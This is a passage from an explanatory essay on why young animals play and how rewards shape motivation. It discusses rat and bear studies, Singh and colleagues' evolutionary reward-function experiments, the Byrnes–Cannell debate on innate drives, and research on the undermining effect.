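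Fagen and Fagen used statistical models to adjust for the cubs' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers, and concluded that these factors did not fully explain the link between play and survival. This makes it more plausible that play helps cubs survive. But a model can adjust only for what researchers have recorded, and only as well as they have recorded it. For example, an unnoticed infection could make a cub play less and later kill it.

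### Rats without playmates

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly preventing some animals from playing, but it is hard to do this without changing other parts of the animals' lives. A rat caged alone can't sleep against, groom or learn from other rats, as well as being unable to wrestle with them. Sharpe argued that even in captivity, nobody had managed to stop young mammals from playing without disrupting their lives so much that the results were impossible to interpret.

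Bell and colleagues tried to deprive young rats of play without depriving them of company. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes how they housed the rats with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults, which do not play with juveniles. Rats with three companions should differ from rats with one if the number of companions matters, whether those companions are siblings or adults, and rats raised with siblings should differ from those raised with adults if play matters, whatever the number.

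Ryan and colleagues cite several studies, including Bell's, showing that juvenile play changes the development of the frontal cortex in rats and hamsters, in areas involved in movement, social behaviour and flexibility. In Knowable Magazine, Pellis says that rats without playmates grow up with less developed prefrontal cortexes, poorer short-term memory and weaker impulse control. They are also worse at fighting, mating and coping with unfamiliar places. But lack of play may not be the only cause, because an adult companion is bigger than a sibling, may dominate the young rat and may compete with it differently for food. And a difference in the brain is a benefit only if it helps the animal do something.

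*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* provides stronger evidence about adult behaviour. Males deprived of play for as little as two weeks when young mounted females less often in two tests, weeks to months after returning to group housing. This happened even in rats that had some social contact during the deprivation, so isolation alone does not explain it. Play-deprived females, like the males, were hyperactive soon after the deprivation. They also did worse on a test of their motivation to help, but showed no effects on the other tests. It is hard to see why females would need play so much less than males if it prepares rats for adult life in general.

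Other deprivation results are weaker. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* describes only modest effects of three weeks' isolation at the age when rats play most. The study mainly tested whether isolation would make rats with a particular mutation worse off than ordinary rats, and isolation mostly did not.

Pellis suspects that rodents need only a little play to develop a normal prefrontal cortex. That could explain why deprivation has effects while natural differences in playfulness often don't. If pups need five minutes of play a day, comparing one that plays for ten minutes with one that plays for twenty will show no benefit, but depriving a pup of all play would reveal one. This doesn't explain why a pup would play for twenty minutes when it needs only five, since the extra play uses energy.

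### Preparing for surprises

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play trains mammals for the unexpected. A wrestling rat loses its balance, gets pinned and has to recover, in a setting where mistakes are fairly safe. If the hypothesis is right, play should make an animal better at handling many kinds of surprises, but perhaps no better at routine fighting or hunting, so researchers may have been testing the wrong skills. The hypothesis could also explain why some animals handicap themselves in play.

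*The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* contrasts this with the motor training hypothesis. In early versions of that hypothesis, play strengthens muscles for occasional tasks such as escape. In later versions, it helps muscle fibres and connections in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, to develop at a sensitive age. The hypothesis predicts that play improves movement even in familiar conditions.

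Pellis's rats fit the idea that play trains animals for surprises, since those deprived of play coped badly with new environments. Playful ground squirrels also became more willing to explore an unfamiliar place, in a correlational study that Ryan and colleagues cite. The otters fit the idea less well, because practice at improvising should help with an unfamiliar problem like getting a treat out of a tennis ball. Supporters could reply that the puzzles tested dexterity and that nothing sudden happened. Unless researchers list what counts as a surprise before the experiment starts, supporters can explain away almost any failure. Researchers could, for example, let two groups of rats learn to cross a beam equally well, then tilt it without warning and compare how well they recover.

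### Play as a by-product

Some play may have no benefit of its own. Jean-Baptiste Leca, who studies macaques that play with stones, told Knowable Magazine that play could be a side effect of a useful urge to explore. He has seen no evidence that handling stones helps the monkeys learn to use them as tools. Octopuses apparently play little in the wild but readily play with toys in a tank, where they have food and no predators. If wild octopuses rarely play, it is hard to see how their play could have evolved for its benefits.

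Play could be a by-product despite its disadvantages. Suppose curiosity lets an animal raise 5 per cent more young, and the play that comes with it reduces the number of young by 1 per cent. Selection will keep both unless some animals inherit the curiosity without the play.

In Burghardt's evolutionary model, which Pellis and colleagues develop, play can begin as a by-product and become useful later. At first, fragments of adult behaviour appear early in young animals whose parents feed and protect them. If these fragments appear reliably, the developing brain can come to depend on the experience. Selection may then change the play, for instance by making bouts of wrestling longer.

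Play "fighting" in mouse-like rodents probably began as early sexual behaviour. When rats play they compete to nuzzle the nape, and Djungarian hamsters compete to lick the mouth, as they do in adult sexual encounters, whereas in serious fights both try to bite the rump and lower flanks. A sexual origin would help explain why male rats deprived of play fighting have trouble mating. It also suggests that researchers should examine the movements an animal practises in play before deciding which adult skill to test.

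Pellis and colleagues' family tree of these rodents suggests that their common ancestor had moderately complex play, which became more complex in some descendants and simpler in others, some of which lost it almost entirely. Pellis and colleagues think play disappeared where its benefits were too small, though it could also have disappeared because the young developed differently or had less spare energy. Play is known in only five of about thirty phyla, the largest groupings of animals, so it is unlikely to have the same function in all of them.

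### Are the benefits worth the costs?

To compare a delayed benefit of play with its harms, researchers need to express both in terms of reproduction. If play lowers a young animal's chance of reaching adulthood from 50 to 49 per cent, the survivors must raise about 2 per cent more young (0.50/0.49 ≈ 1.02) to make up for the loss. Energy complicates this comparison, because the energy used in play could instead have improved the animal's condition as an adult. *The practicality of practice* models this choice for an animal whose chance of reproducing depends on both its energy and its ability. In this model, practice has to improve ability enough to make up for the energy it uses.

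No study described here measured both what animals gain from play and what they lose by it. The squirrel experiment measured caution in metres, and the rat experiments measured mounting, which need not lead to more pups. Sharpe found that play used energy in meerkats but did not find a benefit. The bear study comes closer because it measured survival, which already reflects whatever deaths play caused. If the link is causal, play was worth its risks for those cubs up to independence, though the study did not measure how many young they later raised.

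The best-established delayed benefit of play is therefore a narrow one. Young male rats need some play to develop normal sexual behaviour. Play plausibly also helps brown bears survive and makes ground squirrels more cautious, but the evidence for both has other possible explanations. Caro's findings on cats and Sharpe's on meerkats are evidence against the popular claims that kittens become better hunters by playing with objects and that all young mammals learn to fight by wrestling.

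Ground squirrels may offer the best chance of a complete answer. Ryan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which females that played more as juveniles were more likely to wean a litter as yearlings. Researchers could repeat the play-interruption experiment with a better control for contact with people, then count how many squirrels survived hibernation and how many young they weaned the next summer. Even a negative result would be useful if the experiment were large enough to detect a difference of a few per cent.

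## How can a reward felt now serve a benefit that comes years later?

Male rats that can't play when young mount females less often as adults, according to *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*. A juvenile has never mated and has no way to find out what wrestling will do for him later, so something other than that benefit must make him wrestle now.

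### Why the young cannot learn it for themselves

A reinforcement learner can handle some delay. The kitten in the hallway learned to set off from the bedroom even though the food came only at the end of the walk. But play's benefits come much later. If each step lasts a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes, yet with γ = 0.99 a reward that far away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, of its full value. To give a benefit two years away even half its full weight, the learner would need a γ of about 0.99999999.

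Removing the discount doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 1, a fight won in adulthood would count in full, but it would still come too late to teach the juvenile anything. The kitten learned the value of the hall by walking through it many times, but an animal has only one childhood, so it can't use what it learns as an adult to change how much it played. And if play helps animals escape predators, those that played too little may not survive to learn from it.

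The adult benefits of play-fighting also cannot make it a secondary reward for a juvenile, because the juvenile has never experienced them. A child may practise the piano because adults tell her she will be glad of it later, but a young squirrel cannot learn about later benefits this way.

Natural selection can link a reward to a later benefit, even though the animal can't. If animals that find wrestling rewarding leave more young, and pass on the trait, more of the next generation will find it rewarding too, and none of them has to know why. But the reward has to depend on something the brain can detect at the time, which may have little in common with the benefit.

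| Activity | What the brain can detect and reward now | Benefit that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Play-fighting | touch on the nape, a partner that pounces back | normal mating, perhaps better fighting |
| Exploring | something new or badly predicted | finding food faster, knowing where to escape |
| Eating sweet food | a sweet taste | energy to grow, survive and reproduce |

The table includes the nape because it is the main target in rats' rough play, as *Facial Indicators of Positive Emotions in Rats* notes. A rat learns nothing about its future mating from a touch there. Similarly, people like artificial sweeteners even though they supply almost no energy. The immediate reward only needs to have accompanied the benefit often enough among the animal's ancestors.

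### Judging a reward by the life it leads to

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) turned this idea into a method in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which a researcher judges its whole life. The best reward function is

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, a rule that sets how much reward the agent gets in each situation. An agent with this rule lives and learns in an environment drawn at random from some range, and h is the complete record of its life. F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of meals eaten. E[…] is the average over many environments and lives, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average. The agent tries to maximise its reward and never learns from F.

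One candidate reward function rewards fitness directly, for example with 1 for every meal. The best candidate is at least as good as this one, and it can be better only because agents have limits. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. For anyone who knows less, it helps to want intermediate things such as food and sex.

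In this method, the search for a reward function can capture whatever stays the same across environments, while each agent learns what is particular to its own environment. For example, a kitten can inherit a liking for things that scurry, but it has to learn where the mice live in its own barn.

### Two boxes and no food

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues looked for a reward function that would make an agent play with objects. The agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid, where barriers with gaps in them separated four rooms. Two of the grid's four corners held boxes, in one of six possible arrangements, and the boxes stayed there for the agent's whole life.

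The agent could move, open a box or eat. A box it opened was half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent could eat the food inside only during the half-open step, because the food escaped once the box was fully open. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The agent was full for one step after eating and hungry the rest of the time.

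In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The second version was an extreme model of childhood, when an animal can play but nothing it does yet counts towards fitness.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a reward between −1 and 1 that depended on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes, but not on where the agent was. The table compares the best of these with the best one that depended only on whether the agent was hungry.

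| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: meals only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: meals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
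| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout, the best reward function gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, even if the agent didn't eat. When food was available only in the second half, it gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for every other hungry state. The −0.01 still encouraged the agent to open boxes, because it was 0.04 more than the agent got for doing anything else while hungry. Only the difference matters, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

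That small advantage explains why this reward function beat rewarding meals alone. During the first 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for meals got −0.01 whatever it did. It explored at first, because its estimates started close to zero and everything it tried looked worse than what it hadn't tried yet. But with more exploration, all its estimates would drift towards the same value, −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, leaving it no reason to go near the boxes.

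The agent with the best reward function spent the same period learning to reach the boxes and open them, so it was ready to take advantage when food appeared. The function rewarded only opening boxes. The agent had to learn the route itself, because the boxes were in different corners in different lives.

The agent also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. An open box took ten steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box was usually shorter, so running between them brought more food than waiting. The agent rewarded only for meals mostly stayed near one box. Some reward functions made opening boxes so rewarding that agents did it even more often but didn't take the time to eat the food they found.

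### A worm in one of three corridors

The second experiment rewarded something more general. A simulated bird lived on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square.

The bird planned its moves with a model that assumed its current observation told it everything it needed to know. This made it expect worms where it had found them before, including at the end of a corridor it had just emptied. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

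reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took on the previous step earns 1 − 1/1 = 0 from the second part, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The search for the best weights gave a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, so the bird got more reward for doing something it hadn't done lately than for eating.

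Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate an average of 409 worms, while birds that moved at random ate 61. Birds rewarded only for eating ate about one, because their inaccurate model of the world usually left them stuck waiting for worms that weren't there. Exploration stayed useful throughout the bird's life because the worm kept moving, so a bonus that disappeared as the grid became familiar would have left the bird stuck again.

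### A continuum, and what the search left out

Singh and colleagues take these results as support for a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, which their coauthor Barto prefers to a sharp boundary. Sex is closely related to evolutionary success and childhood play only distantly, but neither is the same as having descendants. They add that every primary reward could, in a strict sense, count as intrinsic.

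The continuum is useful for thinking about why rewards exist, but the psychologists' definition is about whether someone acts for a separate outcome. The reward for a half-open box depends on a specific event in the world and is as large on the thousandth occasion as on the first, like points in a game. Singh and colleagues call it intrinsic because opening a box leads to food only indirectly. The reward for the bird's neglected actions depends on the bird's own history, so engineers would call it intrinsic as well.

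The experiments prove that a reward for play can raise fitness, but they are weak evidence about what evolution did. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that the search could find a reward for playing with them. They chose how quickly boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile, and they chose which values to try after experience with these environments. Play had no downside for the agents in the first half of life, because there was no food to miss and no predator to meet. Opening an empty box is also exactly the skill the agent needs later, whereas catching a ball is only loosely like catching a mouse.

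The choice of features also determined what kind of reward each search could find. In the box experiment, the agent could be rewarded for specific objects but not for novelty, while the worm experiment allowed the reverse. A search that offered both would be more informative. I expect specific rewards to win when every generation needs the same skill, and general ones when the useful skill keeps changing.

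### A drive to wrestle, or a drive for control?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, have argued at length about whether young animals play because of specific rewards or general ones. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, calculates rewards from many inherited rules, such as ones for avoiding pain and eating sweets. The second, made up of the cortex and several other regions, learns how to earn those rewards. Byrnes thinks one of the inherited rules makes young animals want to play-fight.

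Cannell thinks that a few general drives, combined with learning, explain most of what Byrnes attributes to specific drives. In replies that Byrnes included in the post, Cannell names empowerment and the value of information as the main signals behind an infant's decisions, and says that fun probably emerges from them. Both men use "empowerment" more loosely than engineers do, to mean having plenty of options in the future.

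They disagree about why a young animal wants to start play-fighting. But both think that animals inherit some skill at it and learn much of the rest, and Cannell accepts that sexual attraction is partly innate.

Byrnes argues that an animal can't have learned to want to play from the results, because the benefit may be years away. Cannell replies that empowerment, a preference for situations that leave the animal with more options, exists to solve this problem. An animal that always has this preference doesn't have to foresee adult fights, since options tend to be useful later. His example is a chasing game between his dog and cat. When the dog pins the cat down, the cat has few options left, so it learns to avoid being caught.

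Byrnes answers that a reward for empowerment explains how the cat plays but not why it plays at all. Suppose a free cat can reach any of eight places in a room, and a pinned cat can only squirm or lie still. The free cat has log₂8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and the pinned cat has log₂2 = 1 bit, so the reward gives the pinned cat a reason to escape. But a cat on a table with the same eight places within reach already has 3 bits, so the reward gives it no reason to jump down and provoke the dog.

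Cannell could say that the cat jumps down to gain information, because a dog is harder to predict than a sofa. That would explain early games well, but it would be a weaker explanation of why young rats and meerkats keep wrestling with littermates they have known all their lives, unless growing siblings stay unpredictable enough to be interesting.

Byrnes also points out that a drive for control can only lead an animal towards what its brain already treats as giving control. Pouncing will be useful to a kitten and useless to a baby bat, but neither has any adult experience to learn this from. Cannell replies that a newborn doesn't need such foresight, because it starts with what it can influence now, such as its own limbs, and its body largely determines what it will practise.

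### Why do baby bats flap?

Byrnes argued that bats must have a specific drive to flap, because flapping achieves nothing for a newborn bat or a newborn human, yet bats do it constantly and humans never do. Cannell thought the difference lay in their arms, since a general drive for control would make a bat flap its long wings and a baby flail its short arms.

The claim about newborns is wrong for at least some species. In *Morphological, olfactory, and vocal development in big brown bats*, pups made no attempt to fly until they were seven or eight days old. After that, they flapped when researchers hung them by their feet and encouraged them. Most could fly properly at 27 or 28 days. *Rapid behavioral changes during early development in Peters' tent-making bat (Uroderma bilobatum)* reports that several pups held on to the roof with their feet and flapped hard enough to generate lift between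 days 27 and 34. This flapping stopped by the end of the following week.

This timing fits Cannell's account fairly well. *What Factors Shape the Flyability in Bats?*, a 2025 review, reports that bats' wings keep growing for weeks after birth. A pup with larger wings can feel the lift it produces, so a reward for control would begin to encourage flapping at about the right age. But an inherited drive could also emerge at that age, just as sexual interest in humans emerges years after birth.

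It is also unclear how much flapping helps. *Behavioural Patterns and Postnatal Development in Pups of the Asian Parti-Coloured Bat* reports that pups that flapped and spread their wings more first flew at a younger age but did not master flight any faster. They may have flown earlier only because they were more active. Flapping might also be an inherited movement that pups perform without any reward, in which case neither side's explanation would apply.

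### Rats that have never fought

The evidence from rats favours Byrnes more clearly. Rats without a cortex still play, which he takes as a sign that the drive lies in older parts of the brain. Cannell reasonably replies that small mammals depend less on the cortex than humans do, so the finding may not extend to people. But in his own account, an animal chooses between options by using a learned model of the world to plan ahead, and a rat without a cortex should be bad at this. If it still plays much like other rats, its wish to play probably doesn't depend on such planning.

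Byrnes also argues that animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight. Such animals can't be copying a fight or knowingly preparing for one. Some of play's appeal also seems to depend little on experience of play. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats that grew up with less chance to move about in play, or with less social play, responded to tickling by a human as positively as other rats did. The researchers suggest that the response to a touch on the nape or belly is simpler and perhaps more innate, while responding well to an active partner may take practice.

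Rats also want to play more after time alone. *Effects of Maternal Deprivation and Complex Housing on Rat Social Behavior* notes that this motivation peaks after 24 hours of isolation. A specific drive for play could build up as hunger does. But a rat alone in a cage also goes without new information and has little to control, so Cannell's general drives might build up too. The experiments in which rats chose a playful partner over a drugged one are harder for him to explain, although a playful partner does respond more.

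Play signals are another part of Byrnes's case. Dogs bow, chimpanzees pant in a way that resembles laughter, and rats make calls at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. If each animal learned to signal through a general drive for control, different litters would probably invent different signals. Their similarity across a species suggests that animals inherit them. Cannell concedes that general drives don't explain why playing animals hold back from hurting each other, and suggests that a form of empathy or altruism might. Still, an animal could inherit a signal for play without inheriting a separate desire to play.

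Byrnes considers it obvious that play-fighting exists to make animals better at real fighting, but this looks doubtful, because meerkats that played more did not become better fighters. *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats* adds that rats give up some control over their partner during play, so each wins about as often as the other. This is an odd way to practise winning, and it doesn't look like a simple drive for control either. However, Byrnes's argument for an innate drive works equally well if play instead prepares rats to mate or to cope with losing their balance.

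### Danger and safety at once

In *A Theory of Laughter* (revised December 2024), Byrnes proposes what the brain might detect during play. He starts from an older idea, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, that humour grew out of mock fighting in apes. On this view, laughter is a play signal. It shows a partner that a bite or a shove is not the start of a real fight, which makes the game less likely to turn into one.

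Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces laughter when two conditions hold together:

1. There is some evidence of danger, or of high stakes more generally. This is the kind of signal that raises the heart rate.
2. There is stronger evidence that the situation is safe.

Being tickled by a friend meets both conditions. An unexpected touch on the neck is alarming because an enemy could do serious harm there, but the friend's presence is reassuring. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the alarm overwhelms the sense of safety and the person pushes the hand away. Laughter should therefore be most likely at a moderate level of alarm.

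The two conditions match the supposed purpose of play. Alarm is a sign that the situation resembles one that will matter later, and safety means the animal can practise with little risk. Neither requires the animal to know anything about adult life. If the same circuit also makes the experience rewarding, that would show how a brain could reward practice years before it is useful.

Nobody has found the circuit, but one candidate is the parvafox nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, because destroying it cut rats' laughter-like calls more than tenfold. Byrnes thinks these cells are more likely to control defence, and that the damage may have affected the alarm signal or neighbouring cells. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, a 2025 review, reports activity in the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray when people laugh at being tickled, but many other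 regions were also active, and most of the studies it draws on set out to explain laughter rather than tickling.

The theory is also hard to test while "danger" and "safety" remain so loosely defined. Byrnes admits that he could explain away many counterexamples by saying that the real signals differ from what those words ordinarily mean. But he has changed the theory in response to at least one objection. It originally had a third condition, that the person must be in a social situation. He dropped it after an autistic reader said it didn't fit their experience, and after he came to think it wrongly predicted that autistic people would never laugh.

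Even if Byrnes is right about laughter, his circuit explains wrestling and chasing better than it explains quieter kinds of play. A kitten patting a ball shows little sign of alarm, and a bee rolling one has no playmate to reassure. Cannell's drives for information and control fit these cases more easily, since a ball moves when the animal pushes it and doesn't always go where the animal expects. A kitten may wrestle with its sister for one kind of reward and pat a ball for another.

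## What happens when an outside reward is added to an enjoyed activity?

In several well-known experiments, people who were rewarded for an activity they already enjoyed ended up doing less of it than before they were rewarded. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, or the overjustification effect, because the reward gives people more reasons than they need to do the activity. If the outside reward simply added to the enjoyment, a child who draws for fun would draw more while an adult gave her prizes and return to her old habits when the prizes stopped.

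### Puzzles and felt-tip pens

According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), most psychologists in 1971 explained behaviour by the external rewards and punishments that followed it. Harlow's monkeys, which got worse at their puzzle once it held food, did not fit this explanation.

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, gave 24 students a set of blocks that fit together into many shapes. Each student came for three sessions. Half earned a dollar for every puzzle they solved in the second session, and the others were never paid. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the blocks, read magazines or do nothing. The table shows the average time they spent on the blocks during the break.

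| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248 seconds | 314 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Never paid | 214 seconds | 206 seconds | 242 seconds |

From the first session to the last, the paid students' playing time fell by about 50 seconds, while the unpaid students' rose by about 28. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* gives the combined difference as 77.6 seconds. More than a third of this difference came from the unpaid students playing longer rather than the paid students losing interest. Deci wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease", a suitably cautious claim for groups of twelve. When he praised students instead of paying them, their motivation tended to increase.

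Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned certificates. Children who had expected the award spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise. The first group also drew less than before the experiment, while the other groups showed no significant change.

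The surprise certificate is the most informative part of the design. Both groups of winners drew pictures and received the same certificate, so knowing about it beforehand, not receiving it, must have put some of them off drawing.

### Which rewards do harm?

By the 1990s, there were enough experiments to average their results, and two groups of psychologists who did so reached different conclusions. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that the undermining effect was minimal and of little consequence for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan then combined 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found a clear effect. They reported their results as the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

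| Reward | Time people chose to spend afterwards | Interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | −0.28 | no reliable effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spends less time on the activity than about 66 per cent of unrewarded people, instead of 50 per cent. The effects on reported interest were less than half as large, so people may stop partly because they think the rewarded part is over, even if they still like the activity almost as much. Tangible rewards tended to reduce motivation more in children than in college students. Surprise rewards, and those that didn't depend on doing the activity, had no reliable effect.

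In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed, partly because it combined dull tasks with interesting ones, when people have little interest in a dull task for a reward to undermine. If, for example, rewards changed later engagement by −0.4 for interesting tasks and +0.3 for dull ones, the average over equal numbers of each would be −0.05, which looks like almost no effect.

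In a new analysis in 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated dull tasks from enjoyable ones. They found that rewards raised interest in dull tasks, but that expected, tangible rewards could reduce interest in enjoyable ones if they were only loosely tied to performance. Cameron and Pierce had also argued, with Robert Eisenberger, that a reward for meeting a definite standard or for beating other people can increase interest. So the two sides came to agree that a promised prize just for taking part can do harm, but they still disagreed about prizes for good work and about how worried teachers should be.

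### What a simple learner would do

Suppose that doing a puzzle is worth 1 in itself and brings 2 in pay, and that the two add up, as in the weighted sums that designers give artificial agents. A simple reinforcement learner comes to value the puzzle at 3. When the pay stops, each attempt brings a reward of 1, and the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

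After the first unpaid attempt, the puzzle's value is 3 + 0.1 × (1 − 3) = 2.8, and after the second it is 2.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 2.8) = 2.62. After twenty it is 1.24, and it keeps approaching 1 without dropping below it. If reading a magazine is worth 0.9, the learner will prefer the puzzle before, during and after the pay. A learner that kept separate estimates for paid and unpaid puzzles could return to 1 immediately, but it wouldn't go lower either.

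Deci's paid students and the children who expected a certificate did fall below their starting level. The simple learner also cannot explain why a promised certificate has such a different effect from a surprise one. A certificate the learner expects is less of a surprise, so the learner would raise its estimate by less. But that gives it no reason to draw less than a child who never heard of certificates. Something must lower the activity's own reward or make the learner count something else against it.

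### A stopwatch in the scanner

Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, looked for signs in the brain that payment reduces intrinsic motivation. People in a scanner played an enjoyable game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch as close as possible to five seconds. One group earned money for each success in the first session and nothing in the second. A comparison group was never paid for successes. When playing was optional, the people who had earned money played less than the comparison group. Activity also fell in their prefrontal areas and anterior striatum, the front part of a region that responds to reward.

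Murayama and colleagues concluded that a single valuation system combines the value of the pay with the value of the task. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* (2026) draws on later work to argue similarly that incentives and interest engage the same dopamine circuitry and often occur together.

The fall in brain activity doesn't show that the players enjoyed the stopwatch less, because the simple learner would also respond more weakly, at least until it got used to playing without pay. A player who expects 3 from a success and gets 1 has a prediction error of 1 − 3 = −2. Greater brain activity also doesn't always accompany greater interest. *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, by Marsden, Ma and colleagues, reports that people who spent more of their free time on a task generally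 had weaker responses in some regions. The scanner results are therefore good evidence that withdrawing pay affects brain regions involved in valuing things, but they don't establish why people stop playing.

### Three ways to fall below the start

One explanation is that people infer their own motives from what they do. A child who draws for a certificate may conclude that she draws for certificates. In the puzzle example, she would lower her estimate of the puzzle's own worth from 1 to perhaps 0.6, and its value would fall towards 0.6 and stay there until something changed her mind. This explains why a surprise certificate does no harm, since she can't have drawn for an award she didn't know about. It fits less well with the stronger effect in children, who are presumably worse than students at reasoning about their own motives.

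Deci and Ryan blame a loss of autonomy. They think people enjoy an activity partly because they chose it, and a conditional reward removes that part of the enjoyment by putting someone else in charge. Praise can increase enjoyment, because it makes people feel they are good at something. Lepper and Greene found in 1975 that being watched by an adult could also reduce children's later interest in an activity. This suggests that feeling controlled matters even without a prize, although a child who knows an adult is watching might also conclude that she is playing to please the adult.

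People might also judge what they get against what they have come to expect. A prediction error alone won't take the value below 1, but disappointment can if it is itself unpleasant. Suppose the learner subtracts the pay it still expects from each reward, and that this expectation starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth after each unpaid attempt. The first unpaid attempt now feels like 1 − 2 = −1 and the second like 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The value falls to 2.6, then 2.26, and reaches 1 after nine attempts. It falls to about 0.70 after eighteen, then starts to recover.

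These explanations make different predictions over time, because disappointment should wear off, while a new belief about one's own motives should last until something overturns it. Deci's eight-minute break was too short to show this difference.

### How long does the dip last?

In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, Goswami (2016) tracked people's choices one at a time. Each person made 30 choices between a 30-second maths problem and a 30-second video. After the first eight choices, some people could earn 5 cents for each correct answer over the next ten, then made the last twelve choices without pay. Goswami told them in advance that the pay would end, to limit disappointment.

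In the first study, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88 per cent of the time while they were being paid. On the first choice after payment stopped, this dropped to 53 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the group that was never paid. But over all twelve unpaid choices, the two groups hardly differed, at 66 and 65 per cent. When Goswami pooled ten studies with 1,098 people, the dip was again brief, and people who had earned money later chose maths slightly more than before and reported more interest in it.

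Goswami thinks people wanted a rest after working hard for the money. In another study, some people did an easy, unrelated activity for 90 seconds when the pay stopped, and the dip disappeared. Others did a version that required choices, which took more effort but gave them a greater sense of autonomy, and the dip remained. If loss of autonomy caused the dip, making choices should have reduced it.

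Varying the amount of pay is a further test. More money should seem more controlling and give people more reason to think they did the activity only for the money.

| Pay per correct answer | Chose maths on the first unpaid choice | Chose maths over all twelve unpaid choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 53% |
| 1 cent | 45% | 52% |
| 5 cents | 45% | 60% |
| 50 cents | 63% | 74% |

The best-paid people kept choosing maths, the opposite of what both accounts predict. Van den Berg, Zou and colleagues (2023) offered different groups maximum bonuses from nothing to $10 for a memory task and found that the amount made no difference to intrinsic motivation.

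A need for rest cannot fully explain the earlier experiments, because the nursery school children had at least a week to recover after earning a certificate and still drew less. Unlike the children, Goswami's volunteers had signed up on a website for paid tasks, and they received $1.75 for taking part. In an interview with Rucker, a researcher who studies the timing of rewards says that undermining occurs only when an activity is interesting to begin with and people don't already associate it with rewards. The maths problems met the first condition, but people on such a website expect to earn money. The undermining effect may therefore be real for children who enjoy drawing but mostly absent for adults who do paid tasks online.

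### Paying sooner

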